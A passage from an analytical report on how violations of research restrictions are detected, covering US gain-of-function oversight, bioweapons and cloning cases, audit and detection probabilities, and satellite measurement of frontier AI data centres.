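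The pause ended in December 2017. NIH director Francis Collins said at the time that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some MERS researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice in order to test treatments. The wording of the pause covered this work because mice are mammals, but the work did not obviously make the virus more dangerous to people.

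NIH could easily stop a project because it controlled the money, but deciding which projects to stop was harder. In a study published in 2015, researchers combined part of a bat coronavirus with a SARS virus adapted to mice. They had begun the work before the pause, and NIH reviewed it and allowed it to continue. GAO, which used a broader definition, later counted the study as "gain-of-function research of concern".

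### The review framework of 2017

When the pause ended, HHS replaced it with a review of individual proposals. A funding agency had to refer a proposal to HHS if the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A pathogen counted as a potential pandemic pathogen if it was, or was likely to be, both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A virus recovered from nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous it was.

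GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that HHS had no standard for deciding what was "reasonably anticipated". Two agencies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal while both following the framework. If an agency referred no proposals, HHS would have nothing from it to review and no sign that any were missing.

Under the framework, HHS had reviewed two awards for making such pathogens more transmissible, and GAO examined the papers on both. Two is a small number for five years, perhaps because such research is rare or because agencies seldom referred it. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because HHS published little about its reviews. GAO recommended that HHS set a standard for referrals and be more open, but reported that HHS had done neither by December 2025.

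The definition also excluded pathogens with low death rates. In 2022 a federal advisory board proposed reviewing work on those pathogens too. As Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times*, COVID-19 kills a much smaller share of the people who catch it than Ebola does, but it spread so easily that it devastated the world.

### EcoHealth Alliance's grant in Wuhan

EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, won an NIH grant in 2014 to study bat coronaviruses. It passed about $600,000 of the grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH had a contract only with EcoHealth, which had its own contract with the institute, so NIH could not deal directly with the laboratory doing the experiments.

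The paperwork initially worked as intended. In May 2016 NIH staff noticed that the project included plans for hybrid coronaviruses, and asked EcoHealth whether the funding pause covered them. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, argued that it did not, partly because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. NIH agreed in July, on a condition adapted from one Daszak had suggested. If a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus, the researchers had to stop and tell NIH at once.

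U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* is based on government emails about that decision. According to the group, NIH's reviewers discussed the proposal informally, relied on assumptions and did not investigate whether it needed more safeguards. The group criticizes NIH and campaigns for more disclosure about such research, but the condition itself supports part of its complaint, because NIH relied on the researchers to measure the result, decide whether it exceeded the limit and report it.

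The dispute became public in 2021. In September the news site *The Intercept* published hundreds of pages of grant documents that it had sued to obtain. On 20 October NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, wrote to Congress that in one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid virus had become sicker than mice infected with its parent virus. Tabak called the result unexpected and said that EcoHealth had failed to meet the grant's requirement to report it immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the experiment in April 2018, and that its measurements did not show the kind of growth the condition described.

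EcoHealth did not submit its final progress report, due in September 2019, to NIH until August 2021. The HHS inspector general later criticised NIH and EcoHealth for poor monitoring. NIH also asked EcoHealth for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks, which could have shown what the researchers knew and when, but the institute did not hand them over. In 2023 HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five.

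Whether the research counted as gain-of-function still depends on the definition. Tabak told Congress in May 2024 that, in the generic sense of the term, "yes, we did" fund such research in Wuhan. NIH maintained that the work fell outside the narrower definitions in its rules. The evidence that EcoHealth broke the funding pause is much weaker than the evidence that it reported late, because NIH had approved the experiments in advance.

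None of this settles how COVID-19 began, which remains disputed. Tabak wrote that the viruses in these experiments were genetically too distant from the pandemic virus to have become it, but his statement covers only the experiments NIH knew about.

### Boston University's hybrid virus

On 14 October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a paper online before peer review. They had given the original strain of the COVID-19 virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant to learn which parts of Omicron made it milder. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of the mice infected with it, while the original strain killed all of the mice it infected and Omicron killed none.

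Within days, newspapers reported that the university had created a deadly new virus. The university answered that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain. Both descriptions fit the data, because the hybrid was deadlier than one of its parent strains and less deadly than the other. The mice were bred to be very vulnerable to the virus, so the 80 per cent figure is a poor guide to the risk to people.

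NIH learned of the experiment from the publicity. Emily Erbelding, an official at its infectious disease institute, told the news site STAT that neither the university's grant applications nor its progress reports had made clear that it planned this work. The university said that its own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiment, and that it did not have to tell NIH because federal grants had paid only for tools and methods used in the experiment. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* notes that experiments without federal funding, as university officials described theirs, can fall outside the rules.

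The university's argument shows a weakness in any rule that depends on who funds the research. Several sources often fund a laboratory's freezers, animals, staff and methods, and the laboratory decides which source to charge for each experiment. In this case, the work became visible very quickly because the scientists believed they had done nothing wrong and published it, but the virus already existed by then.

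### Private and foreign laboratories

Some federal rules do cover private laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates anyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain dangerous germs and toxins, whoever funds the work. But it covers only the agents on its list, which may not include new or altered viruses. In November 2021, HHS added viruses made by deliberately putting certain genes from the first SARS virus into the COVID-19 virus. This entry did not cover the Boston hybrid, which combined two variants of the COVID-19 virus.

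A longer list would have drawbacks. HHS officials told GAO that adding the COVID-19 virus itself to the list would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories with inspections and reports during the pandemic. The law let the department waive these requirements for at most 60 days in a health emergency.

GAO concluded in the same report that HHS's oversight of privately funded work on enhanced pathogens was limited. GAO repeated an earlier call for a single federal body to assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones. By December 2025 the government had not created such a body, although it had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations on laboratory safety and security that GAO had made over the previous decade.

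A laboratory in Reedley, California, shows how little the federal government may know about private work. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, the city's code enforcement officer, saw a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Harper went inside and found a company making medical tests without a licence. It had almost 1,000 laboratory mice, and refrigerators and freezers full of samples, some labelled with the names of infectious diseases.

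Local and state officials returned with a warrant in March 2023, and the CDC sent a team in May. The team found labels for at least 20 potentially infectious agents but no evidence of germs on the federal select agent list. A House committee criticised the CDC that November for responding slowly and refusing to test the samples, so nobody knew for certain what the unlabelled or mislabelled ones had contained. Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the company with selling misbranded tests and lying to regulators.

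There is no evidence that anyone in Reedley was doing gain-of-function research. But federal officials would have been little more likely to notice if someone had been, because the laboratory had no grant, progress reports or publications. Harper was enforcing building rules when she noticed the hose, a sign that no federal programme was looking for.

American officials can attach conditions to grants for research abroad, as they did in Wuhan, but they cannot enter a foreign laboratory without permission. If they stop the funding, they also stop receiving reports. Laboratories funded only by other sponsors never had to report to American officials.

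### The suspension of 2025

The government issued a broader policy in May 2024, described in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy combined the review of enhanced pathogens with the rules for "dual-use" research, whose results someone could use to make weapons. Agencies had a year to prepare.

President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, just as it was taking effect. Two days later NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. A second notice in June ended support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. NIH also required grant holders to review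 their own current work, as the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* explains.

The government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to an article in the magazine *Science and Technology Review*, reposted by the Chinese news site Huxiu. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus. The later definition seems to have reached well beyond the pandemic threats that started the debate, though some tuberculosis research could involve changes worth preventing, such as drug resistance.

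### The policy of July 2026

The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents it as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. More exactly, it bans federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
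2. disrupting immunity to it or weakening a vaccine against it
3. making it resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reviving an extinct or eradicated agent

The first outcome includes "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. The ban applies only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". A scientist can still receive money for research that could lead to one of the outcomes, but only after a review confirms that it does not meet the definition of banned research.

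The lead scientist must first judge every proposal against these definitions and attest to the conclusion in writing. The university or company must attest that the scientist judged correctly, and a designated official certifies that the application is truthful. If the work might lead to a forbidden outcome, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts must analyse its risks and benefits. They must also plan safeguards, including changes to the experiment, to prevent that outcome.

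The funding agency then reads the attestations of all proposals it is considering and looks for risky work that the applicants failed to identify. It sends doubtful projects to a single independent review body for the whole government. This body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, but the agency makes the final decision. The review body must publish a yearly report. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and their names go on record.

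After the award, if research may have become the forbidden kind, the lead scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. This rule is stricter than the condition on EcoHealth's grant in that it sets a time limit and does not depend on a single measurement of growth. Both rely on the scientist to recognise the result and report it.

A scientist or institution that makes a false attestation, or fails to recognise and report an unplanned result, can lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-science grants. An institution may also be held responsible for a violation by one of its researchers, which gives it a reason to supervise them.

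Grant agreements must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. A lab technician who knows that an attestation is a lie could therefore gain financially by exposing it, whereas the doctor who exposed Hwang Woo-suk lost his job.

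Part of the policy addresses the gap the Boston case revealed. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must look for the same kinds of research among their privately funded projects and report any they find to their main funding agency annually. Senior researchers must also disclose their other sources of support. Boston University, which receives NIH grants, would now have to consider whether its hybrid belonged in such a report.

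The U.S. Government policy does not give agencies the same power over that private work. Institutions are "strongly encouraged" to prevent it, while those with no federal money are encouraged only to copy the safeguards. Ignoring this advice may affect later funding applications, but that would not have deterred the company in Reedley. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would need a new law.

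The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order that led to the policy, set a deadline of 180 days, or 1 November 2025, for a strategy on research without federal funding. More than eight months after that date, the policy provided only for a working group to explore the options.

The government may also learn about private laboratories from what they buy. Under NIH guidance of 13 November 2026, grant holders must, from July 2027, buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Suppliers that screen all their orders will also check customers without grants. Screening can detect worrying purchases, but a laboratory that works with natural samples may not need to make such purchases.

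Foreign research faces tighter limits. Agencies cannot fund life-science work in countries of concern, and elsewhere they must judge whether the laboratory meets American safety standards. If China is on the list, as Huxiu expects, this would rule out another grant like EcoHealth's. The funding ban removes American responsibility for the work but does not make the work easier to observe.

The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. Scientists may use software to design a new biological agent, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

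### The odds of catching a false attestation

Suppose that a scientist falsely attests that a project is harmless. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of such negative attestations each year, chosen at random. If it audits the full 25 per cent, and an audit spots a false statement half the time, the chance of catching any one statement is 12.5 per cent. The chance of catching at least one of four yearly statements is

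1 − 0.875⁴ ≈ 0.41

The 50 per cent success rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured how well these audits work. Changing the assumptions makes a large difference to the result.

| Share audited | Audits that spot a false statement | Chance of catching one statement | Chance over four statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 41% |
| 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 64% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 10% |

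If an audit detects a lie half the time, random audits have at most a 41 per cent chance of catching someone who makes four false statements. That assumes an audit rate of 25 per cent, which is the most the policy allows, and the policy doesn't require any audits. Applicants attest when they propose a project, so someone with a single long grant might make only one false statement. The calculation also assumes that audits are independent, but a lie that fools one auditor may well fool the next. If half of all lies were impossible to spot and audits always caught the rest, the chance over four statements would fall to 34 per cent.

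Staff time may limit audits more than the law does. If agencies considered 10,000 proposals a year with negative attestations, the review body could legally audit up to 2,500 of them. An auditor who only reread the proposal would see what the funding agency had already seen. The auditor would usually need laboratory records or interviews to find a deliberate lie, and those take longer. Any system that samples signed statements, including audits of AI companies, involves the same choice between many shallow checks and a few deep ones.

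A low chance of being caught can still deter people if the penalty is large. If the chance is 12.5 per cent, lying is a bad bet when the loss is more than eight times the gain. Five years without federal money would close many university laboratories, so most scientists who depend on grants have little reason to take the risk for one experiment. The threat is weaker for a company with private investors.

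Violations can also be caught without random audits. Agency staff read the proposals, colleagues know what happens in the laboratory, and other scientists read the papers. According to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, NIH has required institutions since June 2025 to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings, so outsiders can now learn of some risky work when a committee discusses it, before a paper appears. In the cases above, these routes caught, or could have caught, more than random audits would have.

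### The dispute over wording

An attestation is useful only if the person signing it knows what it means. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, as saying that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy will scare scientists away from infectious disease research in general.

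The policy's wording gives them grounds for complaint. Scientists must consider "epistemic" risks, but the policy doesn't define the word. The harmful consequences that trigger the ban include economic losses and "an information hazard", meaning harm from knowledge. The policy opens by ruling out research whose risks exceed its benefits "in any circumstance", but a footnote calls for weighing the benefits of work that contributes to medicines. Two scientists could honestly sign opposite attestations about the same experiment, so an auditor would have trouble showing that a signer had lied.

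Broad wording also affects lawful work. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down research in several of the broadly defined categories would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Scientists routinely study how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and how viruses escape vaccines. Because researchers can be penalised for failing to recognise dangerous results, cautious ones may avoid these subjects or declare far more projects than the review body can handle.

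The U.S. government defends the policy as replacing several complicated and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". It also says that it does not mean to impede basic research or its publication, and that developing essential medical products remains legal. The defence has some merit, because scientists previously had to work out which of several overlapping policies applied, and lists of named germs missed new ones. The policy also defines a "potential" outcome as one that experts would expect with more than trivial likelihood, which is more guidance than the 2017 framework gave on "reasonably anticipated".

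The single standard is still unclear, because people can disagree about what counts as a "non-trivial likelihood". A rule about consequences covers new threats that a list of germs can miss, but it is harder to check and leads to more disputes. The Biological Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion involves the same trade-off. Worked examples could reduce disagreement by showing which ordinary experiments are safe to propose.

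Agencies were supposed to supply that detail by 17 November 2026, 120 days after the policy appeared. NIH repeated the deadline in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and promised guidance on how institutions should apply the rules. Another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days, so they may argue that they have until 16 January 2027.

NIH seems to have missed the November date for its guidance. On 24 November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance, although it included other NIH notices dated 13 and 16 November. The projects that NIH paused in 2025 must wait until the guidance is out and the review body exists.

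## Which features made compliance observable

Seven features could help an outsider notice a breach of a research restriction, and the three biological cases have them to different degrees.

| Feature | Secret bioweapons programmes | Cloning a child | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible end result | Absent, barring an accident | Present: a child whose DNA matches somebody else's | Absent: a vial in a freezer |
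| Large or unusual facility | Partial: large, but much like a drug plant | Absent: a fertility clinic would do | Partial: high-containment laboratories, which also do permitted work |
| Traceable inputs | Partial: imported growth medium in Iraq | Partial: eggs and surrogates, as in ordinary IVF | Partial: synthetic DNA, but not natural samples |
| Funder or licensing body | Absent: the state was the violator | Partial: Britain licenses every clinic, America does not | Present for work on federal grants, mostly absent for the rest |
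| Many participants who might talk | Partial: up to 65,000, but watched and mostly uninformed | Partial: dozens, few of whom would know | Partial: a small team, but free to speak |
| Clear line between forbidden and permitted work | Absent: it depends on purpose | Present: transfer to a womb | Partial: it depends on expected results |
| Reason to publish | Absent | Partial: fame for a scientist, none for a private client | Present: careers depend on it |
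| Delay before discovery | 17 years (Soviet Union); 4 years with inspectors in the country (Iraq) | No confirmed clone; months for the gene-edited twins in China | Days after publication (Boston); about 3 years (Wuhan) |

These grades are rough, and three cases cannot separate the effects of seven features. The individual episodes are more informative.

### Noticing a breach and proving it

The size of a programme mattered less than one might expect. The Soviet programme had over a hundred times as many staff as Iraq's, yet Moscow could deny it for about four times as long as Iraq denied its own. The large Soviet buildings could also have served a drug industry. Size makes violations easier to detect when the forbidden use also looks different from the permitted one, as with the warships that spies counted between the world wars.

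Purchase records exposed Iraq's false claims, but they would have revealed much less about the Soviet Union, with its large drug industry.

A larger programme has more people who might talk, but the Soviet staff worked nearly half a million person-years under the treaty before a senior insider defected. At that rate, a programme of 500 people would run for about a thousand years before someone defected. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single defection, and few workplaces are watched as closely as those of the Soviet programme were. A doctor who had worked in Hwang Woo-suk's far smaller laboratory contacted a broadcaster 15 months after the first fraudulent paper. He understood what he had seen and could reach a journalist, while most of the Soviet staff could do neither. People outside the government's control also exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. According to Wasil and colleagues,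 an opposition group revealed it in 2002, and international inspectors found only afterwards that Iran had broken its obligations.

Funders and regulators see much of the work submitted to them but little other work. NIH noticed the hybrid coronaviruses proposed in EcoHealth's paperwork before the experiments, but learned of Boston University's hybrid from the news. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, recounts in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that Clonaid, which was trying to clone a human, ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the FDA intervened. But the group behind Clonaid had announced its aim publicly, and the company moved its operations to the Bahamas.

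Violators who wanted scientific credit were exposed fastest because they publicized their work. He Jiankui registered his trial, and the Boston scientists posted their paper online. The Soviet and Iraqi governments had no use for such credit. Enforcement can discourage this publicity. Greely suggests that He's prison sentence may make other ambitious scientists more careful about where and how they work. Harsher penalties could therefore reduce the number of violations while making the remaining ones harder to find.

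A clear rule and a testable result rarely bring a possible violation to light, but they can settle the dispute once someone has raised it, as DNA tests did in the Hwang case. Without them, American suspicions about Sverdlovsk lingered for years, and the dispute over EcoHealth's work remains unsettled.

To establish a violation, outsiders therefore needed something that drew their attention and something that ruled out the innocent explanation.

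### Violations that nobody found

All this evidence comes from discovered violations, so it over-represents conspicuous ones. Suppose 100 scientists break a rule. Fifty seek credit, and each has a 90 per cent chance of discovery. The other 50 work quietly for private clients, and each has a 10 per cent chance. On average, observers would find 45 of the first group and five of the second, so 90 per cent of known violators would be credit-seekers, compared with half of all violators. A regulator who concluded that violators usually seek credit would be wrong, and would keep missing the 45 undiscovered scientists who work quietly.

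The delays have the same bias because they are known only for programmes that were exposed, such as the one with the seventeen-year delay. Even the number of bioweapons programmes is uncertain. Public evidence suggests that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had one in the past century, but the records are too poor to settle some of these cases.

Monitoring systems with good records deserve the same caution. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found that the stronger nuclear systems, including those for the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles, have had no known major failures. They detected every known attempt at a serious violation, though there were at most a few. But an undetected attempt would not appear in the record at all. The record is still some evidence that the systems worked, because a large missile force is hard to hide for decades.

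Random audits avoid much of this problem because the auditor's choice doesn't depend on how conspicuous a project is. Suppose American officials audited 500 randomly chosen attestations under the 2026 gain-of-function policy and found five false ones. If auditors detect half of the false attestations they examine, about 2 per cent of all attestations would be false. That rate can't be estimated from scandals alone, so random audits are useful even when they catch few people.

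### What a clean record is worth

Let v be the probability, before anyone looks, that a party is breaking the rule, and d the probability that monitoring would catch it. If monitoring finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability of a violation becomes

v(1 − d) / (1 − vd)

The numerator is the chance that a violation occurs and monitoring misses it, and the denominator is the chance that monitoring finds nothing for any reason, including that there was no violation.

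| Chance that monitoring catches a violation | Starting from 20% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.9% |

The quality of the monitoring makes a large difference if the initial estimate is 20 per cent. If it is 1 per cent, the answer is reassuring even with bad monitoring, but almost entirely because that estimate already assumes hardly anyone would try.

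A long clean record is stronger evidence than a short one only if each year brings a new chance of detection. If monitoring had an independent 10 per cent chance of detecting a violation each year, 17 clean years would reduce the estimated probability of a violation from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent. But a programme that stays hidden in its first year often stays hidden in the second for the same reasons. For example, the Soviet drug industry gave the country's bioweapons programme as good a cover in 1985 as it had in 1975.

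### Signals that fail together

Monitors usually watch for several signatures at once. If the signals have chances p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on of exposing a violation, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Three weak signals with 30, 20 and 10 per cent chances of detecting a violation would together expose about half of all violations. Ten signals with a 30 per cent chance each would expose 97 per cent. If none of the ten detected a violation, the estimated probability that one had occurred would fall from 20 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

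The formula overstates detection when one cause can make every signal fail. Suppose that half of all violators have a cover story that explains away anything a monitor might see, and that each signal detects 60 per cent of the other half. Each signal still detects 30 per cent of violators overall, but ten signals together now detect only 50 per cent, and adding more of the same kind would not raise that figure. A clean record would reduce the 20 per cent suspicion only to 11 per cent.

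In the Soviet case, violations could go undetected because a growing drug industry could explain the satellite images, scientific journals and spending figures. Funders of gain-of-function research can also miss violations, because nearly all their documents come from the scientist they are checking.

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, especially before the 1990s, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* reports that the agency repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. More visits to the declared facilities would not have revealed the others. Other countries discovered the weapons programmes concerned, or the governments running them abandoned them, before they produced a bomb.

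A different kind of evidence is therefore worth more than additional evidence of the same kind. Daley describes a dispute over nuclear tests in large underground cavities, which weaken the seismic signal. The weaker signal affects every seismograph, but a country preparing such a test might leave other signs. Opponents of a test ban assumed that the method would be easy, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of being caught. They were in effect arguing about d, which they could not settle through science alone.

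In Iraq, the different sources had mostly different weaknesses. An official in Baghdad could forge a delivery note for a provincial hospital, but could not change a foreign supplier's records.

### Restraint that owed little to monitoring

Weak demand, technical difficulty or taboo may explain the lack of a confirmed human clone better than the laws and the risk of exposure do. Countries without a ban provide a rough test, because a cloner there would have less reason to hide. Greely points out that many countries have never banned cloning, yet as of 2020 he knew of no recent successors to the people who announced cloning plans in the years after Dolly the sheep. The law is therefore probably not the main explanation.

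Technical difficulty explains part of the silence. The Center for Genetics and Society's *First monkeys, and then us?* (2018) says that the cloning controversies of the early 2000s faded partly because scientists could not clone other primates. The Oregon team that later cloned human embryos had used more than 15,000 monkey eggs without producing a baby monkey. But the announcements did not return after researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, although an attempt to clone a human would still need dozens of women.

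Demand for human cloning also seems weak, though it has not vanished. Greely told Live Science, in *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, that he sees "no good reason" to make human clones. Scientists who wanted stem cells matched to a patient can now make them from ordinary skin cells, and ambitious researchers can turn to gene editing, which is newer than cloning. But in his 2020 essay, Greely mentions grieving parents and billionaires who hope to live forever, and calls the lack of attempts "a real mystery".

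Weak demand and technical difficulty explain the disappearance of would-be human cloners better than a taboo does. Would-be cloners were most vocal when governments were rushing to ban human cloning, and they have disappeared even though companies now routinely clone pets and polo ponies. Public disgust may still make an attempt harder by keeping doctors and clinics away.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 post by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, argued that a pause on advanced AI lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. A commenter replied that a strong taboo might be enough, and asked how many human clones had been born without a police state to prevent them. Barnett answered that, as far as he knew, no well-funded company had ever tried to clone people. He thought a clone might cost tens of millions of dollars and would bring smaller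 and later rewards than advanced AI, which its owner could also copy after building it once.

The commenter's best reply was that eugenics had been popular in polite society before the Nazis. A taboo can destroy demand, so the taboo and low demand are not fully separate explanations. Still, Barnett had the better argument. The lack of clones shows that people may hold back when few of them have much to gain, but it is little evidence of whether a taboo would withstand strong temptation.

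Barnett's post also divides moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted, including the 2014 gain-of-function pause, and those that became lasting bans, such as the bans on cloning. The American restrictions of 2025 and 2026 make the 2014 pause look less temporary than it did in 2023. Demand for the research explains much of the difference, because virologists were eager to resume their experiments. The ban on above-ground nuclear testing is an exception. It lasted even though both superpowers wanted to keep testing, but they could still test underground.

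Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) considers three reasons why nobody has used bioweapons on a large scale since the Second World War: the skills they require, a taboo, and nuclear weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to bioweapons*, stresses skills. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and programmes rarely achieved the expected results however much governments spent. These reasons may explain why states have not used bioweapons, but they did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them. A technically difficult programme should also be easier to notice, because it needs more people and more years. Yet according to a book review published by the Arms Control Association, very little was known about the Soviet programme between 1972 and the first defection in 1989.

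Restraint is common in the wider history of technology. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects examples. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Even without inspectors, the English neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that governments built and forget the abandoned plans. The selection problem also applies to compliance, since people who decide against something seldom leave a record.

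A list of abandoned technologies does not show why people abandoned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are an obvious alternative explanation. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a forum version of his essay, he calls the work an initial primer and says that many of the cases need further analysis. He associates voluntary restraint with a long path to an uncertain payoff, no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. These factors reduce the temptation to proceed but don't make violations easier to see.

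The research group AI Impacts gives social norms more credit in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, which summarises its case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and medical trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Norms and regulation held all three back, although the benefits to society might have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. The group mainly doubts whether anyone in particular could have collected those benefits. A vaccine maker might have earned little extra by finishing a month sooner, so it may not have been strongly tempted. Norms can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

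A ban on something profitable, feasible and easy to hide would be a better test of taboo. But outsiders would have trouble telling whether such a ban was working, because they would see few violations whether or not people complied.

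## The physical footprint of frontier AI training

Frontier AI is profitable and several companies know how to build it, so the success of a limit on training would depend heavily on how hard it is to hide a forbidden run. The largest data centres draw as much power as a city, and outsiders have found and measured many of them. But a run just above a legal compute threshold needs a much smaller site.

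### Power, heat and chips

Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site needs both a large power supply and large cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 29,000 H100s that could reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 35 megawatts.

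The biggest sites are far larger than that. The table gives estimates from late November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
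| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows why power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less capacity. An observer who estimated New Carlisle's capacity from its power alone, assuming its chips were as efficient as Abilene's, would overestimate it by more than half.

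Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest of these sites has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Builders can take a site from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so outsiders usually have many months to notice the construction.

They may have much less time to notice a training run. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one run at 40 per cent of full speed, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two days. Sites often divide their chips among many jobs, but a short run could still begin and end between two satellite photographs.

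### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch's researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they then use satellite images to look for three things that warehouses and factories rarely have together: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment:

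IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The researchers estimate each cooling unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans, which they have compared with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow that converts to about 212 megawatts.

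The researchers estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing its power by the amount each chip needs, including the chip's share of the power used by the server and network. If they don't know which chips the site uses, they assume it has whatever its owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

Epoch thinks that about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site listed at 100 megawatts probably has a true capacity between 71 and 140. Where Epoch's researchers had another figure for comparison, their cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because they had adjusted it using some of the same figures. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When they mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin,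 they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an analyst who had worked on Epoch's database, compares satellite images with companies' announcements. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had begun building a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free, low-resolution image from the day before confirmed that construction had begun. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original schedule was also unrealistic. It first promised to open the site by September 2025 and later gave December 2026 as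 the date for the first phase.

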